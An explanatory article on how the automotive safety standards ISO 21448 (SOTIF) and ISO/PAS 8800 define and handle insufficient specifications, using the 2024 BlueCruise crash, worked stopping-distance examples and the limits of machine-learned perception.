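# Insufficient specifications in the automotive safety standards ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

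## Why did carmakers need a safety standard for systems that have not failed?

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the harm a car can do while every part of it works. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the technology. For example, a camera may be unable to pick out a dark object at night. It can also lie in the specification, the written account of what a function should do, when a car does something dangerous while behaving exactly as specified. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this thinking to components that learn their behaviour from data.

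### A crash without a fault

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Its driver had switched on BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked before the Ford hit the Honda, and the Honda's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect in the Ford that predated the crash (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

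Part of the explanation is a design rule in BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford designed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the figure as 62 mph. The rule exists because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and a car that brakes hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind it.

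But hands-free BlueCruise allowed speeds of up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the driver could take both hands off the wheel even though the cruise control was designed not to brake for a stopped car. The Texas crash happened in that speed range and within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which engineers intend a driving function to operate. For hands-free BlueCruise, these include mapped, limited-access highways with visible lane markings. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule, and in the complaints that NHTSA collected, Ford drivers often described the lack of deceleration as unexpected.

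The rule does not fully explain the crash, because the car also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system with no such cut-off, and that did not act either. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to detect a stationary target with enough confidence to brake at such a speed at night. The NTSB placed the probable cause with the driver, who was probably paying attention to the navigation display and had come to rely too heavily on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The crash therefore involved a design decision, a sensor limit and an inattentive driver, but no broken part, so fitting new components would not have prevented it.

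### The assumption in ISO 26262

The car industry already had a safety standard for its electronics, ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018. It covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which in practice means something the vehicle might do, such as braking hard on a fast road for no reason.

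Under ISO 26262, engineers start with the whole vehicle. They ask what could happen if a function malfunctioned, assess the risk, and set a safety goal for each hazard, for instance that the car must not brake fully without cause. Then they design against the failures that could violate these goals. These include random hardware failures, where a part breaks or wears out, and systematic failures, which come from design mistakes such as programming errors and recur under the same conditions.

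A malfunction is a deviation from the intended functionality, so someone must define the intended functionality before a malfunction can be identified. The ISO 26262 method takes that definition as given. In the introduction to ISO 21448:2022, ISO notes that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The draft that ISO circulated for voting, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), contains the same statement.

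The Texas crash shows the effect of the assumption. Suppose that at 50 mph, a software error had stopped the cruise control from slowing for a stationary car it had correctly detected. That would be a malfunction, and ISO 26262 covers how to prevent such errors. But at 75 mph, not slowing was the intended functionality. An engineer working only from ISO 26262 could confirm that Ford had implemented the 65 mph rule correctly, but would have no reason to ask whether the rule was a good one.

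For older systems the assumption caused few problems. Stability control, for example, acts on quantities that the car can measure on itself, and engineers have decades of experience in specifying how it should respond. But when a function has to interpret its surroundings, its designers must specify what the car should do in every scenario it may meet, and there is no complete list of scenarios. ISO uses "scenario" to mean a sequence of scenes joined by actions and events. For example, a car follows a lorry, the lorry changes lane, and a stopped vehicle comes into view. ISO's reason for the newer standard is that a system that relies on sensing to interpret its environment can behave dangerously even when it is free of every fault that ISO 26262 addresses.

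ISO 21448 supplies measures for finding and treating functional insufficiencies, because this work takes different measures from those in ISO 26262. ISO grants that a bad specification could be considered a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 would already cover. Its reason for a separate standard seems right, though it means that the two standards differ more by the engineering work they describe than by what counts as a fault. ISO also expects that a team writing requirements for a system may use both.

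Under either standard, some risk remains after all the safety measures, and somebody has to judge whether this residual risk is reasonable. The 2021 draft gives the example of a tolerable accident rate per kilometre that engineers derive from traffic statistics.

### From a trial document to a standard

ISO published its first text on the subject in January 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document ISO uses to publish guidance quickly, with the agreement of fewer experts than a full International Standard needs.

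The 2019 text ran to 54 pages and dealt mainly with emergency braking and with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. The levels come from a scale by SAE International, an engineering association:

- At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed.
- At level 2, where BlueCruise belongs, it does both, and the driver must supervise constantly.
- At level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
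- At level 4 it needs no such person within its ODD.
- At level 5 it can drive anywhere a human driver could.

The full standard replaced the PAS in June 2022. It has 181 pages and extends to every level of driving automation. ISO also revised the definitions and added a clause on what manufacturers should do once customers are using the function, such as monitoring incidents.

ISO 21448 does not cover faults, which ISO leaves to ISO 26262, or attacks on a vehicle's security, which it leaves to ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from the beam of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Airbags and stability control are excluded because the industry has well-established ways of designing and testing them, but that exemption depends on the design. In the 2021 draft, ISO pointed out that an airbag might need SOTIF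 work if it fires based on complex sensing of the road and the cabin instead of a simple accelerometer.

ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". One of ISO's examples of foreseeable misuse is a driver who does not pay attention while using a level 2 system. The draft's example of feature abuse is a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The NTSB's finding against the driver in San Antonio therefore does not take the case outside ISO 21448, because a manufacturer working to the standard has to expect drivers like that one.

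The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, exists because of machine learning. Engineers who use machine learning collect a large set of examples, the training data, instead of writing out the rule by which a program recognises, say, a pedestrian. In the most common method, each example carries a label giving the correct answer, such as an outline around a figure in a photograph with the word "pedestrian" attached. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels. ISO 21448 already included the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope, and it has an annex section on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on that section and also adapts parts of ISO 26262.

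ISO/PAS 8800 is broader than ISO 21448 in that it applies to AI systems that need no awareness of the road, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance. But it excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, gives no specific guidance for software tools that use AI, and leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO also acknowledges that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument, a reasoned and documented case that the AI element is acceptably safe.

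A fourth document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, covers automated driving as a whole. It was published in April 2025 and gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of level 3 and level 4 systems. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published.

### Where the documents stand in December 2026

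ISO is revising all of these texts at the same time, and the current versions stay in force meanwhile. Catalogues now list ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 at stage 90.92, the code for a published document that ISO has decided to revise.

ISO made that decision for ISO 21448 in October 2025 and began studying a working draft of the second edition in July 2026. The scope statement for the new edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, matches the 2022 wording, including the phrase "insufficiencies of specification", so the central idea seems likely to survive. ISO/PAS 8800 may change more. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and in March abandoned a proposal to continue it as a PAS in several parts. On 7 October it instead registered two parts of a full International Standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and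 *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The 2024 scope refers to risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", which the new series replaces with "AI errors". It is unclear from the scope statements alone whether the committee is rethinking its categories or only tidying the wording.

DIN, the German standards body, lists two ISO technical reports begun in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The revision of ISO/TS 5083 has been on ISO's work programme since December 2025. The next edition of ISO 26262 is further along. By October 2026, at least one part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, had become a draft International Standard.

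ISO 21448 is voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes it binding. Legal requirements vary considerably from place to place. When Ford built the car in the San Antonio crash, US federal rules set no minimum standard for its driver-assistance features, according to the NTSB. A later federal rule will require automatic emergency braking on most new light vehicles from September 2029. These systems must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, moving or stationary, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, they need only activate, with no minimum reduction in speed. A car travelling at 75 mph could therefore comply with the rule and still hit the Honda hard.

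The United Nations has taken another route for automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task and so do not include BlueCruise. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum where governments agree vehicle rules, voted for what UN News called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show through a safety case, an assurance argument for a whole system, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group behind the drafts, had told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in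 the draft*, 2026).

This approach suits the ISO documents well. ISO describes 21448 as a "general argument framework", and a manufacturer that has worked through it should already have much of the material for a safety case. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations received the text on 28 July and gave the countries party to the underlying agreement six months to object (United Nations, 2026). If more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation fails; otherwise it takes effect no earlier than late January 2027.

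## How does ISO 21448 define an insufficient specification?

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or an inability to deal with certain foreseeable misuse, when one or more triggering conditions activate it. The 2021 draft defined the term considerably more narrowly, as a possibly incomplete specification "leading to hazardous behaviour" in combination with triggering conditions.

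### The definition phrase by phrase

The words "possibly incomplete" mean that a gap is only one way for a specification to be insufficient. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured the safety of its first level 3 system, uses the example of potholes. If the specification does not require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, an analysis under ISO 26262 finds no malfunction, and engineers build no safeguard.

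A specification can also cover a situation but prescribe the wrong response. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) deals with cars that a person drives remotely. A simple rule is that the car should brake if it loses its connection. The rule is complete, but if the car brakes suddenly in traffic, the vehicle behind may hit it. The paper treats a fallback strategy that cannot safely handle foreseeable situations as an insufficiency of specification. Ford's 65 mph rule was just as explicit about what the cruise control should do.

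The final text replaced "leading to" with "contributing to", which better fits cases with several causes. ISO distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. Suppose a camera's requirements leave out overturned lorries. This may do no harm while the radar still detects the obstacle. But if the radar's requirements require the software to ignore stationary objects, the car may drive into the lorry. Neither gap would have caused the crash alone, but both are insufficiencies under the 2022 wording.

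A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that caused the mistake, perhaps low sun on the sign. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, which existed before the car reached the sign but had no effect until then. A trigger can also consist of several conditions that build up gradually.

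A driver's mistake can also be a triggering condition. If someone switches on a highway function in a town and the car fails to stop at a stop sign, ISO calls the mistake direct misuse, because it helps to cause the hazardous behaviour. Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control or an accident worse, but does not cause the behaviour. An example is a driver falling asleep while a hands-free level 2 system is steering.

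After the draft, ISO added indirect misuse to the definition. A specification now also counts as insufficient if it contributes to the system's inability to prevent such misuse, or to detect and mitigate it. In ISO's worked example, a level 2 highway system has a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires an inattentive driver, a condition that stops the camera system from detecting this, and another condition that makes the car follow a wrong path. The example therefore involves two functional insufficiencies, each with its own triggering condition. The San Antonio crash, where the driver was probably looking at the navigation display, comes close to this pattern. If a manufacturer's specification allowed long glances away from the road before any warning, that could itself be an insufficiency, separate from any rule about braking.

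### What changed between 2019 and 2022

The 2019 PAS had no vocabulary entry for a bad specification. Its definition of SOTIF mentioned "functional insufficiencies", but the vocabulary explained only "performance limitation", which it defined as "insufficiencies in the implementation of the intended functionality". Implementation turns the specification into a working car, so the term did not cover a car that correctly implemented a bad specification. The PAS still touched on the idea, in one clause on specifying the function and another on updating the specification.

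| | 2019 PAS | 2021 draft | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for a bad specification | none | insufficiency of specification | insufficiency of specification |
| Term for a technical limit | performance limitation | performance limitation | performance insufficiency |
| Term for what sets it off | triggering event | triggering condition | triggering condition |
| How a bad specification relates to hazardous behaviour | no entry | leads to it | contributes to it |
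| Does the definition of a bad specification cover indirect misuse? | no entry | no | yes |

The change from "event" to "condition" fits how ISO uses the words. An event, such as a tree falling onto the road, occurs at a point in time. Fog or darkness can last for hours, so "condition" describes them better.

ISO also made one example more specific. In the draft, ISO wrote that a car's failure to keep a safe distance "can result from an insufficiency of specification". In the final version, ISO identified the insufficiency as an incomplete specification of the following distance in adaptive cruise control.

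### Vehicles, elements and technical limits

The term applies to the whole vehicle and to its elements. At the vehicle level, the specification describes the intended functionality, which ISO defines as "specified functionality". "Intended" therefore means what the developers specified, even if they wanted something else. ISO adds that this behaviour may differ from what the driver expects, even where it poses no unreasonable risk. At the element level, the specification describes what a part of the system, such as a camera or the object-detection software, must do.

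Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give an example of an insufficiency at each level. A vehicle-level insufficiency might be a specified braking level that is too low for the scenario, so the car brakes too gently even though it meets the requirement. An element-level insufficiency might be a detection range poorly chosen for the ODD.

A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to the same kinds of result when a triggering condition activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example is an object detector that finds too few of the obstacles in front of it. ISO lists limits on computing performance, sensor range and actuation (how the car can steer or brake). Non-electronic parts can also be the source, as when the optical properties of a windscreen affect the camera behind it.

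Detection range appears in both sets of examples, and its classification depends on what the engineers required. A car travelling at 130 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 127 m to stop. If the engineers required the detector to find obstacles at 80 m and it does, the specification is insufficient. If they required 150 m and the detector manages only 80 m in heavy rain, it has a performance insufficiency, although the two cars would behave in much the same way on a wet motorway.

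Engineers can fix a bad requirement by rewriting it, but they need better technology to fix a weak detector. If no better detector is available, they may have to lower the permitted speed in rain, which changes the specification. Ford's 65 mph rule seems to have had a similar origin, since it compensated for a limit of the sensors.

ISO 21448 is not fully consistent about whether a whole vehicle can have a performance insufficiency. Its scope statement mentions performance insufficiencies only for elements, while a note to the definition of functional insufficiency includes the vehicle level. This seems to matter little in practice, because a technical limit at the vehicle level usually comes from an element.

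### Known, unknown and potential insufficiencies

In a note to the definition, ISO states that an insufficiency of specification can be known or unknown at any point in the system's life. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, see the term as ISO's acknowledgement that requirements for something as complex as public roads may have gaps. They also point out that the standard is based on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment for no unreasonable risk to remain.

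By definition, a gap in a specification is an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to handle misuse. A specification that omits the sign for a car park's opening hours is incomplete but probably harmless. When engineers first notice a gap, they often cannot tell whether it is dangerous, so ISO uses the phrase "potential insufficiency of specification" until they have established that it contributes to one of these outcomes. Because the definition depends on a gap's effects, a specification can become insufficient without anyone editing it. For example, one that did not mention electric scooters may have been adequate until people began riding them on the road.

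Under a further note, the definition also covers insufficiencies in derived requirements. Engineers derive these detailed requirements from the main specification, from the assumptions of other systems and from safety analyses, and may store them in a database that nobody in the company calls "the specification". For example, if the main specification requires the car to stop for obstacles, and an engineer derives from this a detection range that is too short, the error falls under the definition.

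The draft version of this note said that the term "includes such derived requirements", which wrongly implied that the requirements were themselves insufficiencies. The final text refers to insufficiencies in the requirements. It also drops the word "safety" before "requirements", so an insufficiency in an ordinary functional requirement can count.

### Why ISO does not simply call it a fault

ISO argues that functional insufficiencies need a separate standard because they require different measures from systematic faults. This is a good argument in the case of performance insufficiencies. ISO 26262 is based on the principle that engineers resolve every error they identify. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement that the car detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 1 m. No current perception system can meet this requirement every time, so intensive testing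 will always find violations. Engineers can improve the system, but they cannot eliminate the violations as they would a programming error. They have to estimate how often violations will occur and design the rest of the car to cope with them.

The argument is weaker for insufficiencies of specification. Once someone notices a missing requirement, an engineer can often write it, much as a programmer corrects a mistake in code. Finding the missing requirement is what's special, because a team could complete an ISO 26262 analysis perfectly and never think of potholes. To find it, the team has to study the situations the car will meet.

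Werling and colleagues report that the separation also requires teams to spend additional effort keeping the work under the two standards consistent. They consider it workable up to level 2 because the driver is the fallback. In a lane-keeping system, for example, engineers following ISO 26262 limit how hard the system can steer, so that no error can throw the car out of its lane. The driver can probably handle a gentler drift, and road tests can show, as ISO 21448 would require, that such drifts are rare enough, for instance one in every 1,000 hours.

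At level 3 the driver is not watching the road, so the components that detect danger and react to it must meet high demands on both faults and performance. Much of the development work is the same for both. BMW's framework therefore unifies the two and avoids the terms "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality". Werling and colleagues find the second term misleading for sensor limits, because nobody intends a car to overlook a pedestrian. That objection applies less to a bad specification, where the intended functionality itself is at fault.

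Confusion between the standards appears even in legislation, such as the German ordinance on autonomous vehicles, which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines. For path and speed planning, the ordinance treats a system as state of the art if its developers follow ISO 26262. The review objects that a car has a functional insufficiency, not an electronic failure, if it lets the time to a possible collision fall too low. The ordinance also presumes that a functional specification is state of the art if the specification follows the part of ISO 26262 on the concept phase. A manufacturer can therefore justify its specification by following ISO 26262, even though that standard assumes the specified function is safe.

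### From a bad specification to an injury

Figures in the standard set out how a functional insufficiency can end in harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain the steps using a car that approaches a stopped vehicle:

1. The car has a functional insufficiency. Its object detector may miss too many obstacles, or engineers may have specified the wrong range for it.
2. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. The stopped vehicle has an unusual shape, for example, and the weather is bad.
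3. The detector produces a wrong output. In this case it reports no object where there is one, which engineers call a false negative. ISO's term for a wrong output that arises in this way is "output insufficiency".
4. The output contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, which does not brake. This creates a hazard, the potential for a collision.
5. The behaviour becomes a hazardous event if it occurs where it can do harm. On an empty road, a failure to brake would hurt nobody.
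6. Harm follows if nobody brings the event under control. The driver might still brake, or the stopped vehicle might move off in time.

An insufficiency of specification at the vehicle level can skip the third step. Every element may produce the output its requirements specify, and the car may still behave dangerously because its developers specified that behaviour. Testing each element against its requirements would then reveal no problem.

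ISO regards the hazard, which arises from the vehicle's behaviour, as the source of the harm. It treats the surrounding scenario and people's inability to control the event only as contributing factors. The NTSB's emphasis was different in San Antonio, where it attributed the probable cause to the driver. An accident investigator and a safety engineer can disagree in this way without either being wrong, because the engineer has to decide what to change in the car.

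ISO 21448 does not explicitly define "hazardous event". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the term can be read either as an occurrence at a point in time, following ISO 21448's definition of "event", or as a combination of a hazard and an operational situation, following ISO 26262. The figures in ISO 21448 suggest something close to the second reading. The ambiguity matters to anyone who has to calculate how often such events occur.

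Czarnecki and Kuwajima add the timing of errors to the chain. A detector that misses an obstacle in one camera image will rarely cause a crash, because it will probably find the obstacle in the next image and the car can brake slightly harder. Danger usually comes from a pattern of errors. Their model, STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), therefore replaces the single wrong output with a sequence of errors and describes their size and timing.

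They demonstrate this with a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. The car should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m short. In an emergency it can brake at 8 m/s². The researchers interrupt the braking at different moments and let the car speed up during each interruption. If the interruptions total less than about 1.97 seconds, the car never hits the other vehicle, no matter when they occur. Above that total, the outcome depends heavily on timing. In their example, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed. Once the total passes 3.57 seconds, injuries in the most severe class become possible.

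If engineers require a detector to find an obstacle in a certain percentage of images but do not specify how the misses may be distributed, a detector could meet the requirement and still miss the same obstacle for several seconds in a row. The requirement would then be an insufficiency of specification, even if the percentage were high.

### A pedestrian between parked vehicles

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to a hypothetical automated car approaching a row of parked vehicles on a straight city street. A pedestrian is about to step out from between two of the parked vehicles, which create an occlusion, an area hidden from the car's sensors. Both pedestrians and parked vehicles belong to the ODD, so the developers have to deal with this scenario.

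The functional insufficiency in this analysis is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. The insufficiency of specification behind it is that the developers specified nothing about occluded areas that may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The hazardous behaviour is that the car keeps following its lane too fast to brake in time, and the hazardous event is the collision.

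Nolte and colleagues use no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how the gap causes the crash. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 10 m from 30 km/h.

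If the pedestrian appears 15 m ahead, the car at 30 km/h stops with 5 m to spare. The car at 50 km/h covers 7 m before its brakes act, has 8 m left, and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. This car may have observed the speed limit, detected the pedestrian as soon as the view was clear, and braked as hard as its specification required. A detector with a longer range would not have helped, because the parked vehicle blocked the view.

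An obvious fix is to add a rule about occlusions. Under the same assumptions, the highest speed from which the car can stop within 15 m is just under 39 km/h. But a pedestrian can also appear at 8 m or 3 m, where the safe speed is much lower. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of continuously adjusting a car's speed so that it could still stop for someone who might emerge, in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*.

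A car passes a large parked recreational vehicle at a distance of 1 m, on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. Under moderate assumptions (a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s²), the car has to begin slowing about 20 m before it reaches the parked vehicle, and for a short stretch it may not exceed 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. With sprinting pedestrians, black ice and very slow reactions, the permitted speed falls below 0.01 m/s.

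In a second simulation, the car passes three recreational vehicles in a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit. The trip takes 16.8 seconds if the car ignores occlusions, 29.1 seconds under the moderate assumptions and 76 seconds under the extreme ones. A collision is still possible under the moderate assumptions, since a child may run faster than 1.6 m/s or the road may be icy. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that their own speed rule is not a suitable solution, which leaves open how to fill the gap in the specification.

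### Who decides what counts as hazardous?

A specification is insufficient if it contributes to hazardous behaviour so, as the pedestrian example shows, an engineer has to know which behaviour is hazardous before calling a specification insufficient. But *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on finding triggering conditions, points out that ISO 21448 uses "hazardous behaviour" many times and never defines it.

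Under ISO 26262, engineers compare the car with its design, since a malfunction is a departure from "design intent", in Koopman and Widen's summary. For ISO 21448, ISO kept the definition of a hazard but replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". Some change was necessary because engineers can't test a design by comparing the car with that same design. But the new word doesn't specify what they should compare the car with instead.

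"Hazardous" can be read in two ways. If it means "able to cause harm", almost any movement past a parked van is hazardous, and nearly every specification for city driving is insufficient. If it means "more dangerous than we accept", what counts as hazardous depends on a prior decision about acceptable risk. The second reading is more useful, and ISO seems to lean towards it. On that reading, a specification that allows 50 km/h past parked vehicles could be sufficient in a society that tolerates the resulting collisions.

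Under the standard, this decision could be part of the driving policy, which ISO defines as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions" at the vehicle level. It could also be part of the vehicle-level SOTIF strategy, a set of requirements for the intended functionality that guides design and testing. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that developers can specify the intended behaviour in the SOTIF strategy, but argues that they need a formalised process to do so. However, the manufacturer specifies both the policy and the strategy, so they can have the same gaps as any other specification.

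Engineers judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable by using acceptance criteria, which draw on an external reference. ISO allows these criteria to include physical parameters that define when a behaviour counts as hazardous. For instance, engineers can compare an unwanted steering movement by a lane-keeping system with the push of a crosswind. Drivers are known to cope with gusts, so the comparison gives a usable limit. There is no such ready comparison for the parked van. Human drivers usually pass it without slowing much, but whether an automated car should do the same is disputed.

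A statistical criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, also does not determine how fast a vehicle may pass a parked van, because it applies to the function as a whole and could allow very different speeds. Every such criterion is based on the idea of unreasonable risk, which ISO 21448 takes from ISO 26262 and which means risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". ISO thus leaves the final judgement to society, but a development team still needs a number for its speed rule.

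Traffic law might supply one. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 covered driving laws only where breaking them could create a safety hazard, and expressly set legal compliance aside. The final scope statement omits this passage. The law also helps little with occlusions. In Germany, as Graubohm and colleagues explain, drivers may generally trust adult pedestrians to obey the rules, but not children. Yet even careful drivers rarely slow to a crawl beside every parked van that could hide a child.

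Rules written for automated cars also leave much open. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians but doesn't describe it. It also requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction, which Graubohm and colleagues consider physically impossible in some scenarios. In the 15 m example, the car that starts at 50 km/h slows by only about 15 km/h. A car that starts at 44 km/h would meet the 20 km/h requirement but still hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

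Some companies have written their own rules. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, has a formal model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In the model's documentation, Mobileye calls it "too defensive" to assume that someone could run out from any occlusion at the limit of human speed. But the model clears the car of responsibility only if the car's average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that a car may have to drive slower than 10 km/h near an occlusion to meet this condition. They also object that the model is mainly about excluding responsibility, which is different from showing that the risk is reasonable.

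The definition depends on an outside standard, as any test of whether a requirement is right must. In practice, that standard may not exist yet for common situations. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which critical scenarios may end in a collision. They see two ways to avoid very slow traffic. Cities can change streets so that people no longer step out directly beside moving cars, or the public can agree that some of these accidents will remain unavoidable. Without such a decision, two careful teams could specify 30 km/h and 50 km/h for the same street, and the definition in ISO 21448 would not determine whether the faster car has an insufficient specification.

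## What changes when a component learns from data?

Once somebody has decided how fast a car may pass a parked van, an engineer can write the number down, but nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in the same way. A rule such as "an upright figure with two legs" excludes wheelchair users and people in long coats, and it includes shop-window dummies. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what a specification for recognising pedestrians would be, and note evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian" and that examples have to supply the rest.

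That is why engineers use machine learning for perception. But the labelled examples then replace the specification, and most safety engineering methods need one.

### Why a training set is a poor substitute

Under ISO 26262, engineers are supposed to specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each more detailed version against the one above it. An assessor can then trace the requirements from a hazard down to the code that prevents it.

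Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers cases that nobody has listed. For example, "Brake for anything in the lane that is more than 30 cm high" applies to a sofa, even if its author never thought of sofas. A training set of a million labelled photographs gives the right answer only for those photographs. The trained program's response to a new one depends on how well it generalises, and the training photographs may not be representative of what the car will meet.

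Training is meant to make the program agree with the labels, so that agreement is not independent evidence of safety. Engineers hold back some examples for testing, but these usually come from the same collection and follow the same labelling rules, so they have the same gaps.

A program can also overfit, which means it learns incidental details of its training set. Dangerous situations are rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. And traffic changes after training ends, as it did when electric scooters arrived.

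Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 still apply without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half no longer apply, even if engineers can read and understand the program. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the program, the testing methods are hardly affected, but about three-quarters of the verification methods no longer apply. These estimates treat the two problems separately. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images usually has both, so it presumably rules out more methods than either figure suggests.

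Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that without specified requirements, confidence in a learned model depends heavily on whether the testing was adequate. The difficulty of specifying correct behaviour then moves to testing, because someone still has to choose the tests and decide which answers are correct.

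### The semantic gap

Safety researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they explicitly specify. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) describes the gap as arising where the normal conditions for completely specifying the intended functionality are absent. "Intended" has its everyday sense here. In ISO 21448, the intended functionality is whatever the developers specified, so it cannot differ from the specification, and ISO's terminology has no separate name for the gap.

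The gap includes more than insufficiencies of specification, because much of what designers leave unspecified is harmless, like the car park sign in the previous section.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces the new risks of such systems to the unpredictable environment and to machines taking over complex decisions from people. The second source seems particularly relevant to the specification gap, because a driver who slows down near a school at three in the afternoon has never had to state the rule and may not be able to.

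Specifications can also be insufficient for software that doesn't learn from data. Ford's 65 mph rule was an ordinary design decision, and Nolte and colleagues stress that the rule about occluded pedestrians would be missing whether programmers or a training procedure produced the software. Machine learning changes how the gap gets filled. A programmer who finds nothing in the requirements about people on horseback can ask somebody. A trained component will respond to a rider in some way that depends on what happened to be in the data, and nothing in training forces anyone to raise the question. Some researchers hope to narrow the gap with explicit causal models of the driving environment.

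### How ISO/PAS 8800 explains an AI error

ISO/PAS 8800 makes the missing specification part of its definition of an AI model, which generates an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge" (quoted by Nolte and colleagues). An AI system is an item or element that uses at least one such model.

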